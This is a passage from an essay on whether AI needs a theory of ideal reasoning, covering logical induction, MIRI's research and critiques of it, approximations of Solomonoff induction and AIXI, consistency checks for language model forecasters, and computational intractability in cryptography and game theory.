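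Another reader, Jacob Cannell, compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-purpose approximations and judge them by experiment. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have said the same in the 1970s. He said that Judea Pearl and others then developed the theory of probabilistic graphical models, such as Bayesian networks, which made many of those rules unnecessary. Cannell answered that this happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that elsewhere the hand-written systems survived until neural networks replaced them.

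In his reply about expert systems, Soares had also imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI builds its models of the world. He strongly expected her to explain an algorithm, but wondered whether Cannell expected the reply "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". So far, developments in AI have favored Cannell's side.

### Machines that prove theorems

Mathematics is the natural place to check whether AI developers needed a theory of logical uncertainty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It was rewarded for proofs that passed the check, and its neural network learned which steps to try and how far a partial proof was from completion. In 2025 the Chinese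 company DeepSeek described improving a language model by rewarding correct final answers to mathematical problems. Neither method relies on logical induction or any other definition of good reasoning about unproved claims. AI companies disclose less about the newer systems that do research mathematics, so such theories may have had some influence, but the published ingredients are text, checkable answers and a great deal of computing. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that the AI field as a whole has come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

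So developers could give machines this ability without the theory, though they might still need a theory to understand the ability or to know when to trust it. A proof in Lean is easy to trust because the checker verifies it regardless of how the network found it. It is harder to know whether to trust a system's 90% confidence in a conjecture that nobody has settled. Even if about nine in ten of its earlier claims at that level turned out to be true, that record may not carry over to unsettled conjectures, because mathematicians tend to settle the easier ones first.

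Soares illustrates the general problem with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One circuit lacked the usual capacitors. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The circuit passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without that computer. Testing in a simulation would not have revealed this weakness unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves. The experimenters had to find out how the circuit worked to predict where it would stop working.

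### Dewey's ten per cent

This is a good argument for understanding AI systems, but it doesn't show that a theory of ideal reasoning would provide that understanding. Daniel Dewey examined that question in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), when he was in charge of technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI. He assessed the part of MIRI's research that aimed at complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making, including logical uncertainty. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call this research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

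Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfactory descriptions of how an AI should reason, and that a badly designed advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But he gave a mature version of this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research was done. He lowered this to 10% after taking other research into account.

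His main reason was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also worried that any approximation efficient enough to run might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. In theory, one might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing from this about how the network works or fails.

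The drop from 20% to 10% was due to a rival approach, which trains systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. It suits existing machine learning methods, and Dewey thought that if it succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little. One commenter objected that this approach might look more promising only because fewer people had criticised it.

Dewey also took into account that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked eight outside academics and its own four technical advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews were mostly unfavourable. This evidence is hard to weigh. A commenter noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured safety research based on it. Dewey didn't regard neglect by experts as conclusive, because he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance even though few professional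 philosophers had taken it up. Logical induction was also better received than the other work. Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $3.75 million, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very positively.

In the comments, Soares explained that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, not to prevent one specific failure. Developers who understand only uncertainty about observations will have to guess at the rest. He feared small early mistakes that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security flaws.

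A further comment suggested that a formal theory could help without describing a whole system. Programmers whose software runs many processes at once can use temporal logic to state conditions such as "every process that requests a resource eventually gets it", then check a design against them. Temporal logic is useful for this even though it doesn't describe the program's memory use or what appears on its screen. This hope is more modest than the one Dewey was assessing, and it has a better precedent.

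Paul Christiano, the main advocate of the rival approach, argued that logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. A trader may predict well for a million days, then fail on the next kind of sentence and distort the market's prices until its losses mount up. Nobody has inspected the trader's program, just as nobody has worked out a neural network's reasoning from its millions of numbers. Replacing the network with a logical inductor would therefore not tell us when to trust the inductor's answers. Christiano expected the most promising remedies to work for both, which he saw as a reason to study the shared problem directly.

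### Momentum or fitness

The question of whether good reasoning has a simple theory underlies these disagreements. In September 2018, Ngo named the view that it does "realism about rationality". The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* quotes his description of it as the mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, but an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings, and no biologist can write down a simple equation for it. Ngo suspected that intelligence was like fitness, since human brains and neural networks are both messy.

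He considered one idea typical of realism: that given the evidence, there is one objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing. Logical induction doesn't depend on that idea. Many different markets satisfy the criterion, and on any day they can disagree completely about an unproved sentence.

Some critics rejected the comparison. Biologists do define fitness mathematically, in terms of an organism's expected number of descendants, and they have a successful theory of how it shapes populations, even though they can't calculate it from scratch for a real animal. On this view, something can have a simple definition even when it is too complicated to calculate, so the complexity of brains is no evidence against a simple theory of reasoning.

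Demski leaned towards the fitness side, but thought the issue mattered less than Ngo supposed. He considered the theory of evolution worth having even though nobody can write down an animal's fitness function. A sceptical colleague replied that imprecise theories are useful only for conclusions that follow from them fairly directly. For example, we can conclude from evolution that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But a programmer who writes "x + y" can build a search engine using it, because addition is reliable enough that she never has to think about the circuits. If a theory of rationality will never be that precise, the colleague argued, AI developers can't build much on it. Demski agreed that this described their disagreement better.

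Another commenter gave a reason to expect good practical methods to differ from simple ideals. The schoolbook way to multiply two $n \times n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps and fits in a few lines of code. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about $n^{2.81}$ steps but is more complicated, and the methods with the best known bounds, around $n^{2.37}$, are far more complicated than Strassen's. If the same is true of methods of reasoning, the best practical ones may look nothing like the simple definition. Chess is mixed evidence, since Deep Blue kept Shannon's tree but owed its strength to a great deal of special machinery.

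Ngo later said that his real doubt was about the limiting case. He accepted the concept of fitness but thought "perfect fitness" made no sense, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. He classed logical induction with AIXI as a study of that limit. Demski objected that logical induction is about how reasoners with limited resources improve, though he granted that MIRI had started from idealised rationality and tried to make it more realistic. Both are partly right, because a logical inductor is always uncertain about something, and so is not perfectly rational, but its guarantees apply only in the limit.

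### The view from 2026

Soares and Yudkowsky eventually came to think that their own attempts to solve the alignment problem had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. The writer who reported their views still thought direct work on the problem was the most useful thing anyone could do, and wanted hundreds of people to try different approaches. Soares and Yudkowsky were judging the research as a way to make AI safe, so it may still have cleared up some confusion about reasoning.

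Ngo has moved in the opposite direction. In his 2026 essay, he argues that both sides had treated an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch, but that people could also use it to make safe the neural networks that were built without it. For that purpose, he is now "excited about agent foundations", the broader field to which logical induction belongs. This answers the objection that nobody needed the theory to build the systems, but it doesn't answer Dewey's, because someone still has to connect the theory to a network designed without it in mind.

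The old dispute came up again in the comments on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, an earlier essay in the same series. A reader doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those of physics. Someone replied that people might have said the same about physics before Newton and about life before Darwin. A subject often looks messy until somebody understands it. But both examples are successes, and the person who gave them conceded that some fields have stayed messy.

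A former research associate of the institute, whose main result on cooperation between programs later appeared in a paper, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are now developing. The associate values the work as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige.

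## Using an uncomputable ideal to design and test methods that can be run

Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete theory of ideal reasoning to fix a real AI system. But an ideal can also help less directly, by suggesting a design that engineers simplify until it runs, or a test for systems built on other principles. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will help in the first way. They say it should be compared to Solomonoff induction rather than to belief propagation, a fast method for approximate inference in Bayesian networks. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, but its basic recipe, "consult a series of experts, reward accurate predictions, and penalize complexity", is now commonplace in statistics and machine learning. They expect logical induction to yield a similar recipe for logical uncertainty, in which experts look for inconsistencies in the combined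 forecast and don't have to predict anything themselves.

### Resemblance and descent

The recipe could have become common without Solomonoff's influence. The practical methods that Garrabrant and colleagues have in mind are ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models. One of the best known is bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996. It trains many copies of a model on random resamples of the data and gives each copy an equal vote, regardless of its accuracy or complexity. Breiman took the resampling from the bootstrap, a way of estimating statistical uncertainty. Boosting does give more accurate models more weight, but it began as an answer to the question in learning theory of whether any method slightly better than chance can be turned into an accurate one. Bayesian statisticians were averaging over hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, long before Solomonoff's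 1964 work.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a reason to distrust any resemblance between a method and the ideal. Solomonoff's definition depends on which of infinitely many universal computers we choose. For any program that makes predictions, we can design a universal computer that runs this program on its shortest inputs, and then stop the calculation before it reaches any others. The program then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, whatever it predicts. To show that a method derives from the ideal, we need evidence that its designers started from the ideal and some sign that the ideal explains part of its success. Two methods from the 2000s clearly meet the first condition.

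### Measuring similarity with a file compressor

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it is given $y$. No algorithm computes either number. But they suggest a measure of how different two files are, the normalized information distance:

$$\frac{\max\bigl(K(x \mid y),\, K(y \mid x)\bigr)}{\max\bigl(K(x),\, K(y)\bigr)}$$

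The normalized information distance between two files is near 0 if a short program turns each file into the other, and near 1 if neither file helps to print the other. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi call this distance provably optimal. Roughly, if two files are close under at least one computable distance in a very broad class, they are also close under this one.

Their practical version takes two steps. Apart from a small error, $K(x \mid y)$ equals the complexity of the two files together minus that of $y$, which removes the conditional terms. Then they replace each complexity with $C$, the size of the file after an ordinary compression program such as gzip has shrunk it. The result is the normalized compression distance:

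$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\bigl(C(x),\, C(y)\bigr)}{\max\bigl(C(x),\, C(y)\bigr)}$$

Suppose two texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes when one follows the other. Their distance is $(1500 - 1000)/1200$, or about 0.42. If the texts had nothing in common that the compressor could use, they would compress to about 2,200 bytes together, and their distance would be about 1.

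Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used these distances to arrange objects in trees, with similar objects on neighbouring branches. In 2005 they reported good results for mammals (from their mitochondrial DNA), viruses, languages, literature, music and handwritten digits. They used the same formula each time and gave the program no information about the subject. The uncomputable definition led to a useful tool, since the practical formula comes directly from the ideal one.

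The proof that the ideal distance is optimal doesn't carry over so easily to the distance computed with a real compressor. For example, one file might contain a million random digits, and a second the same digits with the digits of pi added one by one, ignoring carries. A short program turns either file into the other, so their ideal distance is close to 0. An ordinary compressor can't detect the digits of pi, so it finds no relation between the files and gives a distance close to 1. According to *Normalized Information Distance* (2008), a better compressor brings the practical distance closer to the ideal one and should give better results. But nobody can measure how far apart the two remain. Vitanyi and two colleagues later proved that no algorithm can produce estimates that only fall towards the ideal distance, or only rise towards it.

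We can also use the ideal to test a compressor. A file's distance from itself should be about 0. But gzip finds repetitions only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so if we give it two copies of a 100-kilobyte file of random bytes, one after the other, it can't use the first copy to compress the second, and the distance comes out close to 1. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi's definition of a "normal" compressor excludes this behaviour, and anyone can check for it without computing $K$.

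### Two substitutions in AIXI

AIXI, the ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction, predicts with a mixture of all programs and plans by considering every sequence of actions and observations up to some future step. Neither calculation can be carried out in practice. With 4 actions and 16 possible observations at each step, ten steps allow about $10^{18}$ sequences. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced both calculations and described the result as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

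For planning they used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a random sample of possible futures and spends more of the sample on actions that have done well so far. For prediction they adapted context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the few bits before it. One model might look back a single bit if that bit is a 0, and three bits if it is a 1. With a limit of five bits there are 458,330 such models, but the method averages them all without listing them. For each context $s$, meaning a string of recent bits, it calculates

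$$P_s = \tfrac{1}{2} E_s + \tfrac{1}{2} P_{0s} P_{1s}$$

Here $E_s$ is the probability that simple counting would have given to the bits that have followed $s$ so far. $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ are the same mixture for the two contexts that extend $s$ one bit further back. At the five-bit limit, $P_s$ is $E_s$. Each new bit changes these values for only six contexts. Each decision about whether to look further back multiplies a model's weight by one half, so models that need more decisions get less weight, much as longer programs do in Solomonoff's mixture.

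The agent started without knowing the rules of any game and learned to play several small ones well, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. It improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze, but stayed well short of perfect play. These results were encouraging in 2009, when it was unclear whether AIXI could lead to any practical algorithm.

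The two substitutes were developed independently of AIXI. Context tree weighting was a data compression method from the 1990s, and Monte Carlo tree search came from programs that played Go. The plan for combining them came from AIXI. David Silver, who co-wrote the paper, later led the AlphaGo project, which combined tree search with neural networks. But he had worked on tree search for Go before the AIXI paper, so AlphaGo is weak evidence of AIXI's influence.

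The substitution also limits what the agent can learn. Unlike AIXI, the agent can't learn that the right action depends on something that happened before its context begins, however much experience it gets, because no model in the mixture can represent the connection. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) reduces the problem by letting designers supply background knowledge as logical conditions for the agent to track. This makes the agent more useful, but the designers have to know in advance which conditions matter.

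### Training networks to predict like Solomonoff

More recent work tries to get a neural network to learn the ideal predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used a universal computer to generate training data, with limits on the length of the programs and on how long they ran. The network learned to predict the next symbol of each program's output. This should lead towards Solomonoff induction because a universal computer that runs random programs prints strings with roughly the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture. Call the mixture $\xi$ and the network $\rho$, and charge the network $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever it gave probability $p$ to the symbol that came next. Its average total charge is then

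$$H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can reduce. The second measures how far the network's predictions are from those of the mixture, and is 0 only if they agree. The experiments gave some evidence that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) is explicitly based on an uncomputable ideal, the best possible compressor, which it approximates with a neural network. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text from Wikipedia, inspired the work. The network has just 76,000 or so parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning problems. Large pretrained models do far better but learn from vastly more data.

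How much of the ideal's guarantee survives if the network is slightly wrong? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, answer this with a theorem. Let $\eta$ be the network's excess charge in bits, the second term above, and let $w$ be the weight that the mixture gives to the process that is actually producing the data. The ideal predictor's total squared error is at most a constant times $\log_2(1/w)$. For the network they prove a limit of

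$$\frac{e \ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

If the process has a weight of one in a million and the network's excess is a hundredth of a bit, the limit is about 14 for the ideal predictor and about 11,000 for the network.

The bound is high because a predictor can make large errors after a rare opening while barely raising its average charge. Suppose an opening has probability one in a million under the mixture, but a particular process always begins with it. If we replace the ideal predictor's next 10,000 predictions after that opening with 50-50 predictions, each replacement adds at most one bit to the charge, and only when the opening appears, so the average charge rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on the process that always begins this way, each 50-50 prediction adds a squared error of one half, for a total of 5,000. Li and Teng prove that errors of this order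 are possible for infinitely many processes.

However, the extra error averaged over processes in proportion to their weights is at most about $0.69\eta$. A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly on a rare kind of data. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models combine high benchmark scores with poor performance on unusual tasks. They therefore advise giving a rare task more weight in training if it matters. This advice is familiar, but the theorem can be used to calculate how much protection a given increase in weight provides.

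The danger grows if an agent uses the predictor to plan. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that a planner influences which situations it meets by choosing its actions, and tends to choose actions whose results its model overrates. Suppose one action appears in a thousandth of the training episodes but the planner always takes it. Prediction errors after this action can then have up to a thousand times as much weight in use as they had in training. In the worst case, this factor multiplies the factor for rare environments. An approximation of AIXI can therefore predict its training data almost perfectly and still make bad decisions.

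Sterkenburg is more sceptical about approximating Solomonoff induction. The official reason for treating it as a gold standard is that it eventually predicts every computable pattern. But every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, for example the one that always continues with whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. So no approximation that can be run has the property that made the ideal worth approximating. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and that researchers would do better to ask what their methods assume about the data.

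Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that two standard defences of the ideal conflict. One is that the choice of universal computer, which critics call arbitrary, matters less as data accumulate because the resulting predictions converge. The other is that we can approximate the predictions, although nobody can compute them. But different computable approximations don't always converge, so the second defence undermines the first. These arguments weaken the claim that an approximation is justified because the ideal is. They don't affect the compression distance, which people can judge by its results.

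### Scoring forecasters by an arbitrageur's profit

No comparable method derived from logical induction is in use, but the idea of judging probabilities by what a bettor could win from them has a practical form. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to evaluate forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 today, but if a language model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, we already know that its forecasts are inconsistent.

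They treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate the largest profit that an arbitrageur could guarantee, whatever happens. The prices move as the arbitrageur trades, which keeps the profit finite. If the model gives probability $a$ to an event and $b$ to its negation, the profit is

$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

The profit is 0 when $a + b = 1$. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, the chosen threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the profit is almost six times as large because the formula gives more weight to errors near certainty.

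Two of the ten checks are that a question and its paraphrase should get the same probability, and that the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ should equal the probability of both. Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all with known answers. They used a language model to turn these into groups of logically related questions. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without written-out reasoning, and most were tested on 5,000 groups. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

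The next table shows the correlation between the arbitrageur's profit and the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Lower values are better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
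| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined result is less impressive than it looks, because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only slightly lower than the arbitrage test's. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters, and much stronger models have appeared since. In 2025 Paleka and three colleagues also warned that tests on past events can overstate accuracy when information about the outcomes leaks into a model's training data or search results.

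They also built a forecaster that corrects itself. It asks gpt-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, then answers with the consistent probabilities that the arbitrageur would bet on. This made the model more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its results on other checks or the accuracy of its forecasts. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks without any relevant knowledge by answering 50% to every question.

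Paleka and colleagues don't mention logical induction in their main text or include it in their reference list. They build on earlier consistency checks for language models and on the economist Robin Hanson's design for automated markets. Their work and logical induction both use the older Dutch book argument. Their test uses ten fixed checks and one round of betting, while the logical induction criterion allows any efficient strategy and unlimited time. They suggest letting an adversary search for checks that the forecaster will fail, and such an adversary would be much more like a trader in logical induction.

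### When an approximation is as hard as the original

Approximating an intractable ideal can itself be intractable, though people often propose it as the solution. In a Bayesian network, always answering 50% gives a probability that is never wrong by more than 0.5. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller error, even 0.49, is NP-hard once the network contains observations.

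The argument extends Cooper's encoding of the satisfiability puzzle, where coin flips set the variables and a final node is true exactly when every condition holds. Suppose we observe that the final node is true and use a method whose error is always less than 0.5 to estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above 0, so some solution makes the variable true. If the estimate is less than 0.5, the real probability is below 1, so some solution makes it false. We fix the variable accordingly and repeat the process for each remaining variable. If the puzzle has a solution, this finds one. If it has none, the final assignment will fail when we check it. A fast approximation method with this accuracy would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

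The difficulty comes from the observation. Without one, we can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the event occurs, which typically gives an error of half a percentage point or less. But when there is an observation, we have to discard the runs that don't match it, which is almost all of them if the observation has a probability of one in a million. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomized method for networks in which no conditional probability is close to 0.

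Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij applied such results to psychology in 2011, in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. Some psychologists describe perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Critics object that the calculations are intractable, and these psychologists reply that the brain approximates them. Kwisthout and colleagues argued that approximating the calculations is generally intractable too, so the reply doesn't explain how the brain makes these inferences. They left open the possibility that the brain uses the proposed algorithms. They recommended finding out which features make a problem easy, such as few connections between variables, and checking whether people's everyday problems have those features.

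This recommendation also fits the practical methods above. Neither the compression distance nor the context tree agent computes its ideal to within a known error. Each works on data where patterns that are easy to compute, such as repeated strings or short contexts, capture most of what matters, and people have to find out by experiment which data are like that. A method can work well on such data even if the problem is hard in the worst case. But worst-case hardness does mean that an approximation isn't always easy to compute just because it is an approximation.

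### Closer to the ideal but worse off

Getting closer to an ideal may not help. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best. It states that if one of the conditions for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

Suppose each unit of a monopolist's product costs $20 to make and does $40 of pollution damage, and buyers will take $Q$ units at a price of $100 - Q$ dollars. Counting both costs, the best output is 40 units, sold at $60. The monopolist ignores the pollution, but the output that maximizes its profit, $(80 - Q)\,Q$, also happens to be 40 units. If the government introduces competition but leaves the pollution alone, the price falls to $20 and output rises to 80 units. Removing one of the two departures from the ideal has reduced the net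 benefit to society from $800 to zero.

Faults in reasoning can cancel in the same way. Suppose two newspapers print the same report, which is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% should count the report once and end at 80%. Ann counts it twice, but she also trusts newspapers too little and treats each story as only twice as likely if the claim is true. Her two mistakes together give odds of 4 to 1, which is the correct 80%. If she corrects only her distrust, the odds become 16 to 1 and her probability rises to 94%.

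There is a partial answer for coherence. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel argues that some ways of becoming less incoherent are always an improvement, though others may not be. Suppose someone gives $A$ a probability of 0.9 and "not $A$" a probability of 0.3. If $A$ is true, her squared errors add up to 0.10. She could become coherent by lowering the first number to 0.7, but that would raise the total to 0.18. Moving instead to the nearest coherent pair, 0.8 and 0.2, reduces the total from 0.10 to 0.08 if $A$ is true, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if $A$ is false.

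The coherent pairs lie on a straight line between the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving directly to the nearest point on that line brings her closer to every point on it, including whichever end is true. Moving only halfway also helps. It reduces her error if $A$ is true to 0.085, and it reduces the amount a bookmaker could take from her from 20 cents to 10. Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, shows that similar guarantees hold for larger sets of beliefs, given suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy. So a reasoner who can never become coherent still has a reason to get closer to coherence.

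The self-correcting forecaster has a guarantee of this kind, because the arbitrageur's profit is exactly the minimum improvement in the total log score for the whole group of questions. One likely reason its accuracy still didn't reliably improve is that it reports only one forecast from each group. In the example above, the correction lowers the total error whether or not $A$ is true. But if $A$ is true, the error on $A$ itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04, because the correction mixes a good forecast with a worse one. The gains are also small. If two equally good answers to the same question differ by ten percentage points, averaging them lowers the expected squared error by only 0.0025.

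Staffel's guarantees also don't solve Ann's problem, because her mistakes were about evidence, and her probabilities were coherent both before and after she corrected her distrust. Finding the nearest coherent probabilities can also be hard. A positive probability for a long formula of "and", "or" and "not" is coherent only if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the formula true, so checking coherence means solving the satisfiability puzzle again. Nobody can move towards the coherent probability for a digit of pi without already knowing the digit.

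## When intractability counts against a definition

Intractability does little harm to a definition that people use as a standard for judging methods, but more to one that they use to predict behaviour or to tell someone what to believe. Scott Aaronson's 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that philosophers have thought a lot about which problems computers can solve at all, and too little about how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. That growth matters for definitions used in cryptography, game theory and the philosophy of rational belief, but for different reasons in each.

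### Secrecy against every efficient attacker

Informally, an encrypted message is secure if someone who intercepts it learns nothing about its contents. In 1949 Shannon made this definition exact for attackers with unlimited computing power, and proved that meeting it requires a secret key at least as long as all the messages it protects combined. Public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, can't meet it, because an unlimited attacker can work out the secret key from the published one.

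*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) limited the attacker instead, requiring that extracting any information about the message be hard on average for an attacker with polynomially bounded resources. In an equivalent definition, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one picked by coin toss, and guesses which it is. The system is secure if no polynomial-time attacker does noticeably better than 50%, meaning that as the key length $k$ grows, the attacker's advantage over 50% eventually falls below $1/k$, $1/k^2$ and every other fraction of the form $1/k^c$.

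The definition exposes a fault in any public-key system that always encrypts the same message the same way. An attacker who knows the message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both with the published key and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext. A secure system therefore has to use randomness.

Like the logical induction criterion, this definition refers to infinitely many opponents. In the version given in lecture notes from Boston University, the information the attacker wants may be an uncomputable function of the message, and the process that produces the messages may be uncomputable too. This causes no trouble because nobody who uses or studies the system has to compute either one or list the attackers. Cryptographers instead use reductions, which are proofs that any successful attacker would yield a fast solution to a problem they believe to be hard.

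For example, Goldwasser and Micali's own system encrypts one bit at a time using two published numbers, $n$ and $Y$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender picks a random $r$ and sends the remainder of $r^2$ after division by $n$. To send a 1, she sends the remainder of $Y r^2$ instead. The receiver has chosen $Y$ so that the number sent for a 0 is always a square (the remainder of some whole number's square) and the number sent for a 1 never is.

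With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $Y = 6$ and $r = 2$, a 0 becomes 4 and a 1 becomes 24. The receiver knows the factors, so he can divide 24 by 7 and get a remainder of 3. The squares in this system leave 1, 2 or 4, so he reads a 1. Nobody knows a fast way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the factors when $n$ is large.

Suppose an attacker's program can recognise squares slightly better than chance, answering "square" for 60% of the squares and 40% of the other numbers. To classify a particular number, we can multiply it by each of 1,000 random squares, which disguises it without changing whether it is a square, and give the results to the program. We should get about 600 answers of "square" if the number is a square and about 400 if it isn't, so a cutoff at 500 will almost always classify it correctly. A weak attack on the encryption therefore gives us a reliable method for recognising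 squares, so the attack can't exist if there is no fast method for doing that.

This argument covers every attacker at once because it uses only the attacker's answers. Many theorems about logical inductors have the same structure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of $A$ and "not not $A$" converge by describing a trader that would exploit any market where they didn't. These proofs don't require working through a list of traders, as the logical induction algorithm does. So the impossibility of checking a market against every trader is no objection to using the criterion as a standard.

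Cryptographers have fast systems but no proof that any public-key system meets their definition of security, since such a proof would also show that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. Garrabrant and colleagues proved unconditionally that their algorithm meets the logical induction criterion, but they have no fast algorithm that does.

### From limits to key lengths

Goldwasser and Micali's definition also describes only a limit. A system might satisfy it even if anyone could break the system at key lengths up to a trillion bits, much as a logical inductor can misprice sentences for a trillion days. A bank has to choose a particular key length, so in the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others began to put explicit bounds in their theorems, an approach known as concrete security. Such a theorem might rule out any attacker that runs for at most $t$ steps and has an advantage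 above $\varepsilon$, rather than all polynomial-time attackers in the limit.

In the argument about squares, the program answered "square" 20 percentage points more often for one kind of number than for the other. If the difference is $\delta$, we need roughly $1/\delta^2$ disguised copies to get a reliable answer. For an attacker that runs for $2^{72}$ steps and achieves a difference of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, we need about $2^{40}$ copies, so the reduction gives a method that takes about $2^{112}$ steps.

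The US standards agency NIST estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit $n$ takes about $2^{112}$ steps. If no better method exists, this argument excludes attackers with that small advantage only if they run for fewer than about $2^{72}$ steps. Excluding attackers that run for up to $2^{112}$ steps requires a key that takes $2^{152}$ steps to break. NIST estimates $2^{128}$ steps for 3,072 bits and $2^{192}$ for 7,680, so the required length is between those two. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have complained since the 2000s that people often cite a security proof and then choose a key too short for the proof to apply.

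Logical induction has a partial counterpart. The paper's algorithm puts a definite limit on each trader's winnings, and the limit holds on every day. But nothing corresponds to the length of a key. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the user's multiplications about four times slower and, by NIST's estimates, makes the attacker's work about four billion times greater. A reasoner who sets prices can't gain a similar advantage, because she has to be able to compute more than the traders she is protecting herself against.

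### Equilibria that players can't find

Game theorists use Nash equilibrium partly to predict behaviour, and intractability is a serious problem for that use. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, and no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, both players choose each option a third of the time. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, so there is always one to use as a prediction. His proof relies on Brouwer's fixed point theorem and provides no efficient way to find an equilibrium.

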